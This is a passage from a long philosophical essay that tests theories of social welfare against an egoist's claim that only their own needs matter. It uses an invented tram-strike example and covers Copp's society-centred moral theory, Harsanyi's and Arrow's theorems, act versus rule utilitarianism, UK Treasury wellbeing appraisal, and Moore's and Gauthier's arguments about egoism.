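Every vital need belongs to some particular person, so an agent can always ask why anyone else's needs should matter. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), the philosopher David Copp started from the needs of a whole society instead. He held that a moral code is justified for a society if it would be rational for the society to choose that code over any other, and that a choice is rational if it serves the needs and values of whoever makes it.

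David Braybrooke, who had listed what citizens, parents, householders and workers need, later called Copp's theory a secular version of Thomas Aquinas's natural law theory. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp found the comparison surprising but largely accepted it. In both theories, moral claims are true because of facts about what enables people to live together in thriving communities.

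### From a society's needs to a moral code

Copp separates moral claims, such as "torture is wrong", from standards, such as "do not torture anyone". A standard is a command, so it cannot be true or false, but it can have a standing that makes the matching claim true. Similarly, it is impolite to wear a hat indoors if people generally follow a rule against it and following such rules makes company more pleasant. General acceptance of a standard is not enough to make a moral claim true. If members of a society firmly supported a ban on birth control, but a code that permitted it would serve their society better, Copp thinks their moral belief would be mistaken.

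Copp roughly defines a society as a population that lasts for generations and within which people mostly find their friends, partners and livelihoods. The union and the tram company are not societies in this sense, so an organiser cannot justify a moral code just by showing that it suits the union.

Gampel's review of *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp's 2007 collection of essays, lists some of the things Copp thinks a society needs: physical integrity, harmony among its members and peaceful relations with its neighbours. A society must also enable its members to meet their own needs, since otherwise it cannot meet its own. Copp thinks all societies have the same needs, although they may require different rules to meet them in different circumstances.

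Copp asks which moral code the society would be rational to choose. The society doesn't have to vote on the code, and its members' motives are irrelevant to that question. Copp also ignores the moral values that the society already has. If he counted them, a society of egoists could justify egoism by pointing out that they valued it.

### A rule against free-riding

The strike shows how to get from these needs to a particular rule. Under a code that required people to serve only their own needs, the conductors would almost always go to work, and nobody would get the $30. Cooperation would fail in the same way wherever people could enjoy a benefit without paying for it, such as clean drains or a reliable tram service. A society needs cooperation in such cases, so it would do better with a code that required people who benefit from a joint effort to contribute to it. If that rule belongs to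 the best code, it is true that free-riding is wrong, and a conductor who works through the strike and takes the $30 does wrong.

An egoist could reply that inspectors and fines would secure cooperation just as well. Isserow (2023), in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, gives a reason to doubt this. Rules that people do not value for their own sake require heavy, expensive penalties, and people stop complying when the penalties break down. Norms against sex outside marriage, for example, lost much of their force once contraception removed the risk of illegitimate children and cities gave people more privacy. A code that people value for its own sake probably costs less to enforce, but this is a claim about how people behave, and the egoist can ask for evidence in each case.

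The rule does not require every conductor to strike. If 80 strike and the 20 who work each pay $8 to the strikers, all 100 end up $22 better off, compared with $20 if everyone strikes. A conductor who says "I need my wage" could go to work and pay the $8 without being a free-rider.

The rule may not even apply to this strike. The passengers belong to the society too, and they lose $5,000 while the conductors gain at most $2,200. Copp does not judge codes by adding up dollars, but a society might still cooperate better under a code that forbade tram strikes. It might not if conductors who could not strike turned to sabotage. We would need to know a good deal about labour relations to decide. Gampel notes that Copp presumably needs some quantitative measure of how well each code meets the society's needs.

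### An answer to Zink

The agent in Zink's objection could take over each personal account of needs by adding "mine", but that is harder to do with Copp's theory. Peace between a city and its neighbours is not one conductor's need, even if the conductor benefits from it. Copp can also describe such needs without using moral words, which allows a test that Dewey's requirement of fairness did not. The conductor and the organiser could give the theory to a sociologist with no opinion about the strike and ask which rules would reduce violence and keep people cooperating.

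The exclusive claim fails on either reading. A society would do badly under a code that required everybody to serve one conductor, or one that required each person to serve only themselves. The priority claim may hold as a permission. People usually know their own needs best and are best placed to meet them, so a good code would probably let them put themselves first within limits. The equal claim also holds, because the society must enable its members, including the conductor, to meet their needs.

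Copp later dropped the part about rational choice. He had hoped to explain the authority of morality by the authority of rationality, but the standard of rationality then needed its own justification, and that justification might need another. In what he calls the basic version, a code is justified if having it would enable the society to meet its needs, and advance any non-moral values it has, better than the alternatives would. He holds that the authority of morality consists only in this fact, but admits that putting it so briefly is "dogmatic and oversimplified".

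### Which society?

People can belong to more than one society at once, since a city and the country around it may both be societies. If the city would do better with a ban on tram strikes and the country would do better with strong unions, striking is wrong relative to the city and permissible relative to the country. Copp accepts this relativity and compares it to weight, which depends on whether an object is on Earth or Mars. But a conductor who belongs to both societies still has to either work or strike.

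Copp's discussion of an imaginary moral dispute between two planets suggests a way to choose the society whose needs count. As Gampel reports it, the answer depends on which code would best meet the needs of the society that includes everyone in the dispute. This would stop the conductor and the organiser from each picking a group that left out their opponents. It would also make the passengers' society the relevant one if the passengers complained. However, people on opposite sides of the world can disagree about morality without interacting enough to form a society.

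Outsiders may fare worse. Gampel asks why a society could not thrive by teaching its members that outsiders deserve no moral consideration, and suspects that most societies have done this. A society's need for peaceful neighbours protects outsiders only if they are strong enough to cause trouble. Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, maintains that people in other societies, animals and even features of the environment might have moral status in their own right. This is consistent with his theory, because a code could tell people to care about foreigners for the foreigners' own sake, even if the code were justified by its benefit to the society. Similarly, a shop may do best by hiring assistants who really care about customers. But foreigners would have this status only if the society did better under a code that granted it.

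### Can a society need an injustice?

The same difficulty arises inside a society. Anton Leist, in *For Society* (1997), argued that moral philosophy should not put society at its centre, and that Copp's theory has "nasty" implications. A society might meet its needs best by keeping a class of servants in ignorance. Copp (1998), in *Morality and Society*, replied that moral truths could in principle have been different but are most likely "morally necessary", and that his relativism allows for moral universals. On his theory, a standard is universal if it is justified for every society. Whether any standard against servitude meets this condition depends on the facts, so his reply makes the nasty result unlikely but does not rule it out.

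Isserow offers more evidence that the facts are favourable. She defends a related theory by Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, who identify moral truths with rules from nearly the best possible sets of norms for stable cooperation. Slavery and foot-binding have existed, but this does not show that they belonged to such a set. Foot-binding began as a sign of status, since only the rich could afford to immobilise potential workers. Once everyone did it, everyone was worse off, but no family could stop alone without harming its daughters' chances of marriage. Oppression also makes people resentful, which leads them to resist. For example, women in Saudi Arabia protested against the ban on their driving by driving a convoy through Riyadh.

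This is a fairly good argument against oppressing a large class of people, although some slave societies lasted for centuries. It is much weaker when the victims are few. Suppose a city could end a wave of riots by blaming an innocent conductor. A general rule that allowed this would frighten everyone, because anyone might be blamed next. But a rule that allowed it only for members of a tiny, hated minority would frighten hardly anyone else, and the minority could do little to retaliate. Copp can say that a society has to enable its members, including the minority, to meet their needs. But a society can survive and even prosper while failing a few of its members. To protect everyone, he would have to say that a society needs each member's needs to be met, and it is not clear what fact about societies would make that true.

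### Whether societies have needs at all

One might also doubt that anything except a living creature can have needs. Perhaps "the city needs peace" is just a short way of saying that its residents need it. If so, Copp's theory rests on the needs of individuals. He must then combine different people's needs, much as some theories add up people's welfare, and the agent can ask why other people's needs should count.

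If a society's needs are separate from its members' needs, the two can conflict. Suppose that everyone on a remote island would be better off moving to the mainland. Their society would end if they left, but it is hard to believe that leaving would be wrong. The society's need to continue would seem no more binding on them than a houseplant's need for water. Copp's later statements of the theory fit the first interpretation better, since they emphasise rules that let people get along, meet their needs and live flourishing lives. That makes the theory more attractive, but also closer to a theory about individuals than it first appeared.

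### Kitcher and the failures of altruism

Philip Kitcher, who works in Dewey's pragmatist tradition, gave a historical account of what ethics is for in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Early humans lived in small bands. They responded to one another's wishes often enough to live together, but not reliably, and someone who shared food with a companion one day might snatch it the next. Kitcher calls such lapses altruism failures. They led to quarrels, and making peace took a lot of time. People gradually learned to restrain themselves by following shared rules, and the lapses became less common. Kitcher regards ethics as a social technology for reducing altruism failures, and moral progress as an improvement in how well it works.

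On this account, someone who counts only their own needs is an example of the problem that people developed ethics to solve, not someone with a rival moral theory. Kitcher can also describe an altruism failure without moral words, as a case in which one person does not adjust their aims to what another person wants. But not every such case needs a remedy, since nobody should adjust their aims to suit an arsonist. In the strike, a conductor disregards the other conductors' wishes by working and the passengers' wishes by striking. Both are altruism failures, so Kitcher needs some further basis for saying which one ethics should correct.

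He also has to explain why rules that arose to keep the peace in small bands should protect people who cannot disturb it. Isserow cites his point that the poor increasingly have the technology to retaliate violently, which makes very unequal societies liable to collapse. That risk gives the rich a reason to care about the poor, but it does not protect a lone passenger.

### No common judge

Even if morality condemns free-riding, the conductor may ask whether to do what morality requires. Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, takes up this question with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take the throne. Morally, Gyges ought to have remained a shepherd, but from the standpoint of self-interest he ought to have done what he did. Copp holds that neither standpoint overrides the other, and that there is no fact about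 what Gyges ought to have done, all things considered.

His argument is a regress. To establish that one standpoint is supreme, we need a standard that ranks it above the rest. The standpoint's own standard can't establish this, because every other standpoint can also be ranked first by its own standard. A separate standard would settle the matter only if it were more important than the standpoints it ranks, and we would need another standard to establish that, and so on. Copp likens his conclusion to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no way of combining individual preferences into a social ranking meets certain desirable conditions.

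Henry Sidgwick had reached a similar position in the nineteenth century. As Skorupski explains in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Sidgwick thought that practical reason supports both egoism and an impartial concern for everyone, and that neither reduces to the other. Sidgwick found this troubling, as many people will. If a child is drowning and a rescue would only ruin your clothes, it seems that you ought to save the child. Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, discusses Matthias Sagdahl's reply that the rescue is usually in your own interest too, so the two standpoints don't conflict. That is plausible when only your clothes are at stake. But Sagdahl was also willing to say that someone who could save every Falkland Islander for $200,000 might rationally keep the money, and Case asks what he would say if the price were $3,000.

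Case also gives Gyges a third option, a magic contest whose winner will be the next king. Gyges can use his ring to win it without harming anyone. Entering the contest is morally equal to remaining a shepherd, and it serves his interests exactly as well as murder would, yet Gyges plainly ought to enter. Case concludes that there must be an "ought" that belongs to neither standpoint. But Copp had already allowed that an option may be best without qualification if all kinds of reason favour it. This seems to cover the contest, and it does not help anyone weigh a moral loss against a personal gain.

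Copp still has to explain why morality and self-interest are sources of reasons when the rules of a society of satanic grave robbers are not. His later theory, which he calls pluralist-teleology, is that each genuine system of norms helps people cope with a problem that all humans face. Morality helps them with the problem of living together, and prudence with the problem of governing their own lives. According to UC Davis, his latest book examines this theory and others while defending the view that moral facts are natural facts.

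Case objects that "problem" and "need" are ambiguous here. If a need is whatever most people strongly desire, it is mysterious why needs should determine which norms give us reasons. If a need is something that people morally ought to meet, the theory is circular, because it uses morality to justify morality. Copp can avoid the circularity by choosing the first meaning, and his talk of natural facts suggests that he would. But that leaves the first problem unsolved, and an anarchist who dislikes peace and order will still not see why other people's desires should determine which norms give him reasons.

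The two standpoints conflict for the conductor. If 80 others strike, the conductor makes the most money by working and paying nothing. If the best code for the society contains the rule against free-riding and permits the strike, that choice is wrong, and "only my needs count" is false as a moral claim. The choice may still be in the conductor's self-interest. In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp denies that moral considerations automatically override others. He also denies that people who believe they ought to do something must have some motive to do it. He thinks a moral belief bears directly on what it is rational for a person to do if the belief comes from that person's own values. Most conductors have such values. Isserow compares "human beings have reason to be moral" to "elephants care for their young", which is true because of what elephants are like, despite exceptions.

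A conductor who is one of the exceptions can therefore admit to doing wrong and keep the $30 without a mistake in reasoning. But the conductor cannot add that self-interest is what ultimately matters, because the regress argument counts against that claim too. "I need my wage" gives this conductor a reason to work, but it does not answer the other conductors' moral complaint.

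## Adding up everyone's welfare

Copp compared moral codes by how well they serve a society's needs, but he did not say how to measure this. Economists have tried to measure something similar with social welfare functions, which combine each individual's welfare into a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst. A social welfare function is probably the most exact version of "social well-being", and it might reduce the dispute about the strike to a calculation.

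Jeremy Bentham gave the simplest version of this idea in 1789, when he described a community's interest as the sum of its members' interests. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the view that one should do whatever will bring about the most good, and traces it from Bentham to the twentieth-century economist John Harsanyi. By Harsanyi's time, many economists doubted that anyone could measure and add up people's welfare. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) explains that Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any mathematical function that suited one's ethical or political values.

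Bergson's proposal doesn't help against the agent in Zink's objection, because a function that equates social welfare with the welfare of one conductor is mathematically valid and fits the agent's values. To rule it out, we need an argument for preferring some functions to others, and Harsanyi tried to give one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered choices between prospects, which are options whose results may depend on chance. He assumed three things:

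1. Each individual's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
2. The social ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good.

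He proved that the social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

> W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the fixed weight that it receives, and so on for all n people.

The proof is easier to follow in outline than it looks. By the third condition, the social value of a prospect can depend only on the individuals' utilities, because two prospects that give everyone the same utility leave everyone indifferent. Now toss a coin to choose between two prospects. By the first condition, each person's utility for the coin toss is the average of their utilities for the two prospects. By the second, the social value of the toss is the average of the two social values. So whenever we average everyone's utilities, we must also average the social values. Only a linear function does this, which means multiplying each person's utility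 by a fixed number and adding up the results. (We can also add a constant, but it makes no difference to the ranking.)

Suppose the union can excuse only one of two conductors, and for each of them being excused is worth 1 and missing out is worth 0. If the union tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of ½. If it finds a way to split the exemption so that each gets ½ for certain, both conductors are indifferent between the split and the toss, so the social ranking must place the two options equally. And if it is equally good to excuse either conductor, the toss and the split are each as good as picking one of them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin is fairer than picking someone. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if the conductors care about fairness, their utilities should already reflect this. But it still seems possible to treat someone unfairly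 even if they don't mind.

### What the theorem leaves open

The three conditions do not require the weights to be equal, or even positive. Suppose that one conductor has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The social ranking is then that conductor's ranking. It satisfies the axioms because the conductor's preferences do. It is also indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody is, since everybody includes the conductor. The exclusive claim is therefore compatible with all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

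We can rule out the exclusive claim by strengthening the third condition. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi used a version that mentions only indifference. A stronger version adds that if someone prefers one prospect and nobody prefers the other, the first is socially better. Every weight must then be positive, because a benefit to a passenger that leaves nobody worse off has to count as an improvement. But the stronger version still permits an extreme form of the priority claim, in which the conductor has a weight of a million and each passenger a weight of one.

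Harsanyi did have an argument for equality. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online introduction to the theorem, quotes his view that impersonal preferences lead to the arithmetical mean of everyone's utilities "without any additional ethical postulates". People have impersonal preferences, in his sense, if they choose as though they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 100 conductors has a reason to care about all of them. But the assumption of an equal chance takes the place of an ethical postulate, and a conductor who knows which conductor they are can ask why they should imagine otherwise.

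Equal weights also mean nothing until we can compare one person's utility with another's. If we multiply all of a conductor's utilities by ten, much as we might switch from metres to decimetres, they still describe the same preferences, and if we then divide the conductor's weight by ten, the social ranking stays the same. Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people were factual judgements, based on the principle that anybody with the same biological and social characteristics would be equally well off. Adler, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, writes that welfare economics has never solved this problem. He proposes basing comparisons on the preferences of spectators who sympathise with the people concerned, and he allows these preferences to differ between spectators, so one who sympathises with the conductor and one who sympathises with the passengers might add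 up the effects of the same strike differently.

These utilities may also not measure well-being at all. They come from choices between risky prospects, so a conductor who hates gambling and one who enjoys it may have different utilities for the same wages. It doesn't obviously follow that the wages do them different amounts of good.

The theorem is also silent about scope. It applies to whichever individuals we put in the formula, whether there are 100 or 5,100.

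### What Arrow left out

Four years before Harsanyi's article, Kenneth Arrow had published a result that seemed to show that no acceptable method of combining preferences exists. He looked for a rule that would take every individual's ranking of at least three options and produce a social ranking. He wanted the rule to meet these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have, and always yields a complete and consistent social ranking.
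- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes society's preference.

Arrow proved that no rule meets them all. Majority voting, for example, can fail to yield a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the conductors rank striking now first, striking in spring second and accepting the company's offer last. Another third rank striking in spring first, the offer second and striking now last. The rest rank the offer first, striking now second and striking in spring last. Two-thirds then prefer striking now to striking in spring, two-thirds prefer striking in spring to the offer, and two-thirds prefer the offer to striking now.

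A dictatorship meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one that rules out dictatorship. If society adopted the conductor's preferences as its own, the exclusive claim would therefore meet the other conditions, and Arrow excluded it only by stipulation. Most people would happily accept that stipulation, but it doesn't give the agent an argument against the exclusive claim.

The theorem is less alarming given how little information Arrow's rule can use. Suppose two conductors want the same exemption, one to buy medicine for a sick child and the other to pay for a gramophone. Each prefers to be the one excused. If they swapped circumstances, each would still prefer to be excused, so their rankings would be the same and the rule would have to give the same answer. It cannot take into account how strongly either of them wants the exemption or how much good it would do. If the parent ranks a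 dozen other options between being excused and missing out, and the other conductor ranks none, we might guess that the parent cares more, but the independence condition prevents the rule from using even this indirect evidence.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the independence condition on the influence of logical positivists, who distrusted claims that nobody could test by observation. He considers the condition an unfortunate one to impose on an ethical method, and thinks economists were wrong to treat Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Arrow's individuals are most naturally understood as certain about the options before them, whereas Harsanyi started from choices under risk, which show how strong a person's preferences are. A parent who would rather take a small chance of an exemption than a certain $5 evidently wants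 the exemption a good deal. To add up welfare, we need both this kind of information and comparisons between people.

### The strike in dollars

Suppose that a dollar makes the same difference to everyone's welfare, and that the passengers lose their $5,000 whether or not the strike succeeds. The invented figures then give these totals:

| Strikers | Conductors working | Total for conductors | Total with passengers |
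|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| 99 | 1 | $2,010 | −$2,990 |
| 80 | 20 | $2,200 | −$2,800 |
| 79 | 21 | −$790 | −$5,790 |
| 0 | 100 | $0 | $0 |

If we count only the conductors and 99 of them are striking, the last one should go to work, because that raises the total by $10, all of which goes to that conductor. The sum therefore favours the same act that the conductor wants to do for selfish reasons, whether the money is for medicine or a gramophone. This does not make the exclusive claim true. The $10 counts because everyone's dollars count, and by the same calculation, the conductor should strike if exactly 79 others do, since working would then cost the group $2,990.

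Conductors usually have to decide without knowing how many others will strike. Let p be the probability that exactly 79 others do. Striking costs the conductor $10 whatever happens, and in that one case it wins $3,000 for the group. It therefore raises the group's expected total if p is greater than 1 in 300. A conductor who considers only their own money gets $30 of the gain, and so should strike only if p is greater than 1 in 3. If p is between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3, someone who adds up everyone's welfare will say the conductor must strike, while an egoist will recommend working. They disagree even though both count only dollars.

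Including the passengers reverses the verdict on the strike itself, even though the facts about the strike are the same. The best possible strike now produces a net loss of $2,800, so the best outcome is for everyone to work. If the owners of the tram company pay for the $30 rises and we count them too, their loss cancels the conductors' gain, and even the best strike produces a net loss of $5,800. But if the strike is going ahead anyway and the passengers have already lost their money, a conductor who could be the 80th striker should still join it.

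The assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone also matters. The UK government's guide to assessing public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), gives officials a method for giving more weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes. They divide the national median income by the group's median income, after adjusting for household size, and raise the result to the power of 1.3. If the conductors earn half the national median and the passengers earn the median, each conductor's dollar has a weight of 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.46, and each passenger's dollar has a weight of 1. A strike by 80 conductors is then worth about $5,420 to the conductors in weighted terms and costs the passengers $5,000, so it is slightly better than no strike. A strike by all 100 is slightly worse.

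### Acts or rules?

Many people will think something has gone wrong if, by this calculation, one conductor should work while 99 others strike for everybody's benefit. One response is to judge rules instead of acts. In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart defends the theory and Williams argues against it. Smart distinguishes act-utilitarianism, which judges an act by its own consequences, from rule-utilitarianism, which judges it by the consequences of a rule that everyone should act that way in similar circumstances.

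If we count only the conductors, a rule that everyone should strike yields $2,000, while a rule that everyone should work yields nothing. A conductor who works while the others strike therefore breaks the better rule and does wrong, despite adding $10 to the total. If we include the passengers, the rule that everyone should work is better, so we still have to decide whose welfare counts when we judge rules.

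Smart called rule-utilitarianism "rule worship". If we want rules because they make people better off, he asked, why follow one when we know that breaking it would do more good? He thought it was no answer to say that universal obedience is better than universal disobedience, because some people can obey while others don't. The strike is such a case, since the conductors do best when 80 of them strike and 20 work.

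He also discussed an argument by David Lyons that the two theories recommend the same acts. Whenever an exception to a rule would do good, we can write the exception into the rule. The conductors could adopt the rule "Strike, unless 80 others are already striking", which would yield $2,200 and again allow the last conductor to work. But this rule is useless to conductors who must decide at the same time, because what each should do depends on what the others do. Smart recognised that such cases need different treatment.

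A lottery would help. If each conductor independently had a one in ten chance of being told to work, the chance that more than 20 would work would be less than one in a thousand, and the expected total would be about $2,100, which is more than the conductors would get if they all struck. A conductor who draws "strike" cannot justify working by saying they want the wage, because all the others want theirs too. A rule can therefore let some people work without letting them choose themselves. But an act-utilitarian will still tell a conductor who draws "strike" and somehow learns that 80 others are striking to work anyway.

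### Preferences that should not count

Adding up everyone's preferences means counting the nasty ones too. Suppose that after the strike, the 80 strikers want to make the 20 who worked walk through the depot while everyone jeers. Each striker would pay $5 to see this, and each of the 20 would pay $15 to avoid it. The strikers' preferences are worth $400 and the others' $300, so the total is higher if the jeering goes ahead.

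Smart was willing to count malicious pleasures. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is delighted by the false belief that other people exist and are in agony. Smart thought this universe was better than an empty one, because the sadist is happy and can't harm anyone. He compared our disgust at sadism to the dislike people would develop for cheese if they got an electric shock whenever they tasted it. We hate sadism, he thought, because it nearly always leads to harm. Smart may be right about the solitary sadist, but his argument doesn't help the 20 conductors, whose humiliation is real and happens to be outweighed.

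According to *Individual preferences and social justice*, Harsanyi defined social utility in terms of people's personal preferences, but in a 1977 essay he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it cannot require us to help one person hurt another. He still counted malicious people as members of the moral community, but excluded the malicious part of their character.

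We can partly define malice without a moral judgement, as wanting someone else to be worse off for its own sake. A psychologist could tell that the strikers' wish to jeer fits this definition. But an assault victim's wish to see the attacker punished might fit it too, and many people think that wish should count for something. Resentment is even harder to define. If the strikers object that 20 people took the $30 without giving up a day's wage, the conductors who worked may call this resentment, while the strikers will call it a fair complaint. If we exclude only the resentment that people have no right to feel, we must first know who was wronged, which makes the definition circular.

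Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences would not affect Zink's agent in any case, because a conductor who wants $10 and doesn't care about the passengers bears them no ill will. Harsanyi could exclude this preference only by stretching "antisocial" to cover selfishness, which would assume what he needed to prove.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a more formal distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and external preferences, which are for other people to have or lack one. He argued that utilitarians who count external preferences fail to treat people as equals. If racists want black patients to receive less of a scarce medicine, counting that wish gives those patients less medicine because other people think they matter less. Kind wishes distort the sum too. If people who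 never swim want the town to build a pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own.

This distinction is not circular, because we apply it by asking whose goods a preference is about, and the conductor and the union organiser can agree on that while disagreeing about the strike. It excludes the strikers' wish to jeer, at least if they want the others to be humiliated and not just to be entertained. But the line is not always so clear. Dworkin himself discussed white students who want white classmates for their own enjoyment, but who would not enjoy having them without their prejudice about who deserves a place.

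A purely formal exclusion also discards many preferences that seem worth counting. It discards a parent's wish for a sick child to get medicine, so a conductor who needs the wage only for that purpose has no preference that counts. The child's own welfare still counts, but the parent's distress may drop out of the calculation. It also discards the wishes of passengers who would gladly walk to work so that the conductors can earn a decent wage, and the solidarity of a conductor who strikes for the sake of workmates. The formal version therefore keeps people's preferences about their own lives, which are the self-regarding ones, and excludes all the others. The conductor's claim is limited only because the passengers' self-regarding preferences are counted too.

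### Measuring welfare

The verdict on the strike may also depend on how we define welfare. Suppose the conductors have grown so used to poverty that a pay rise would give them little pleasure, but they want it badly because it would keep their children in school. If welfare is pleasure, the passengers' irritation may outweigh the conductors' gain. If welfare is getting what one wants, the strike seems easier to justify. If welfare means having certain goods, such as education, whether or not people enjoy or want them, the strike may be justified even if the children would prefer to leave school.

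Smart gave a more extreme example, based on experiments in which rats neglected their food to press a lever that stimulated their brains. He imagined people who do a full day's work and then spend their evenings contentedly stimulating their own brains through electrodes. If the tram company offered the conductors such a device instead of $30, a pure hedonist might have to advise them to take it. Most of us would not want that life now, although we would be perfectly content once it began. Smart concluded that "happy" is partly a term of approval, so two utilitarians can disagree about what to maximise because they approve of different things. Utilitarians have to make this kind of judgement before they can add up welfare. But the judgement is about what makes a life good, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whose lives count.

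Governments have to appraise policies while philosophers still disagree about this. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses answers to the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", given on a scale from 0 to 10. A rise of one point for one person for one year is a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. The Treasury valued it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises each participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points, officials value that at £2,600 per person per year. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the bottom of the range is as consistent as possible with the value the government already put on a year of good health. The top comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

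Bahl's *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (2025) gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. The government does not seem to have replaced the method since. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update its wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 document and said that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Departments may not use the guidance much. In October 2026, the World Wellbeing Movement, a campaign group, complained in *Wellbeing and the Budget* that the use of the guidance was "limited and inconsistent".

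A measure based on satisfaction can give a different answer from one based on preferences. The Treasury describes a study of homes flooded by sewage, done for the water company Anglian Water. Changes in life satisfaction implied that a flood did £145,220 of harm per property, whereas surveys of what customers would pay to avoid one implied £101,500. Protection that cost £120,000 per flood prevented would be worthwhile on the first figure but not on the second. Part of the gap may arise because survey respondents were considering hypothetical risks, while the satisfaction figures came from people whose homes had flooded.

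The WELLBY treats everyone equally in one respect. The Treasury notes that studies of life satisfaction typically assume a one-point change represents the same amount of welfare for everybody. An official who used it would have to accept the equal claim and reject the exclusive and priority claims. If eviction would lower a conductor's satisfaction by one point for six months, avoiding it is worth £7,960, which is more than £1 for each of 5,000 passengers. Losing a pound would probably not change the passengers' answers, since life satisfaction is, according to the guidance, a poor measure of very small changes. The survey also doesn't record why people are satisfied, so if the strikers were happier for months because they had humiliated the 20, their happiness would count.

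The UK government explicitly defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents, so a tourist stranded at a tram stop does not count. Children under 10 are residents, but the life-satisfaction question does not suit them. Bahl reports that this leaves about 11% of the population out of the measure, and supports a separate measure for children with the same value per point. In the strike, the conductor's sick child might be among those left out.

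Treasury officials have reason to count everybody in the country because that is their job, but the conductor has no such job. If the sum counts only conductors, up to 20 of them may say "I need my wage" and go to work. If it also counts passengers, all the conductors should work, unless low pay gives their dollars extra weight. A conductor who follows every step can still ask why the total should matter to them. Smart appealed to "generalized benevolence", a wish for good consequences for all mankind or perhaps all sentient beings, which he thought any group worth discussing ethics with would have. He did not claim to prove that the total matters, and he admitted that his appeal would not convince everybody, including people like the agent in Zink's objection.

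## Arguing from one's own needs to everyone's

Smart appealed to benevolence, which the agent in Zink's objection may not have. Some philosophers have tried to do without it by starting from the agent's insistence that the agent's own needs matter. They argue that nobody can consistently believe this about their own needs without accepting that other people's needs matter too.

### Moore on "my own good"

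In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore blamed the appeal of egoism on a confusion about the phrase "my own good". A conductor's wage belongs to the conductor, and so does the pleasure of spending it, but Moore denied that the goodness of these things could belong to anybody. When people call something their own good, he thought, they can mean only that it is good absolutely that they should have it. His argument then goes roughly like this:

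1. An egoist holds that each person's own happiness is the only thing that person ought to aim at.
2. I have a reason to aim at my happiness only if it is good absolutely that I should be happy.
3. If it is good absolutely, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my happiness as I have.
4. So if my happiness is the only thing I ought to aim at, it must be the only good thing there is.
5. The egoist says the same about every other person's happiness, so a great many different things are each the only good thing.

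Moore would have told Zink's agent that the need may be the conductor's own, but if it is "valid", it is valid for the passengers too. However, only the version of egoism that applies to everyone leads to the contradiction. A conductor who believes that everybody, including the passengers, ought to serve the conductor's happiness recognises only one good thing. That view is hard to believe but consistent.

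Egoists have several ways to avoid the contradiction. *The Decline of Egoism* (Shaver 2022) explains that Sidgwick usually stated egoism without the phrase "my own good", by saying that it is reasonable for people to pursue their own happiness. C. D. Broad suggested that an egoist could even agree with Moore that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them, and add that each person is properly concerned only with their own. Many opponents of egoism also think that people should sometimes do less good than they could, for example by keeping a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

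Moore had considered the idea that it is especially fitting for people to aim at their own happiness. He replied that "fitting" could only mean that it is absolutely good that they do so. But this reply assumes that every reason for action comes from absolute goodness, which Broad's egoist denies.

The philosopher David Gauthier stated the disagreement more exactly in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983). He imagines that he and Moore agree that better prospects of survival give him a reason to prefer a nuclear waste dump in the Antarctic to one in Allegheny County, where he lived. Moore would conclude that everyone has this reason to prefer the Antarctic. Gauthier concludes only that everyone whose own prospects would improve has such a reason. His principle is also universal, because it applies to anyone who stands in the same relation to the two sites, but it does not require people in the Antarctic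 to care about people in Allegheny County. In the same way, the conductor can say that a need for a wage or a tram is a reason for whoever has that need.

Gauthier adds that anyone who accepts Moore's argument must give up the standard theory of rational choice as well as egoism, because that theory lets people rank outcomes by their own different values. This consequence does not prove Moore wrong. Few philosophers accepted his argument, though Shaver names Hastings Rashdall as an exception.

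### Medlin's egoist and Kalin's players

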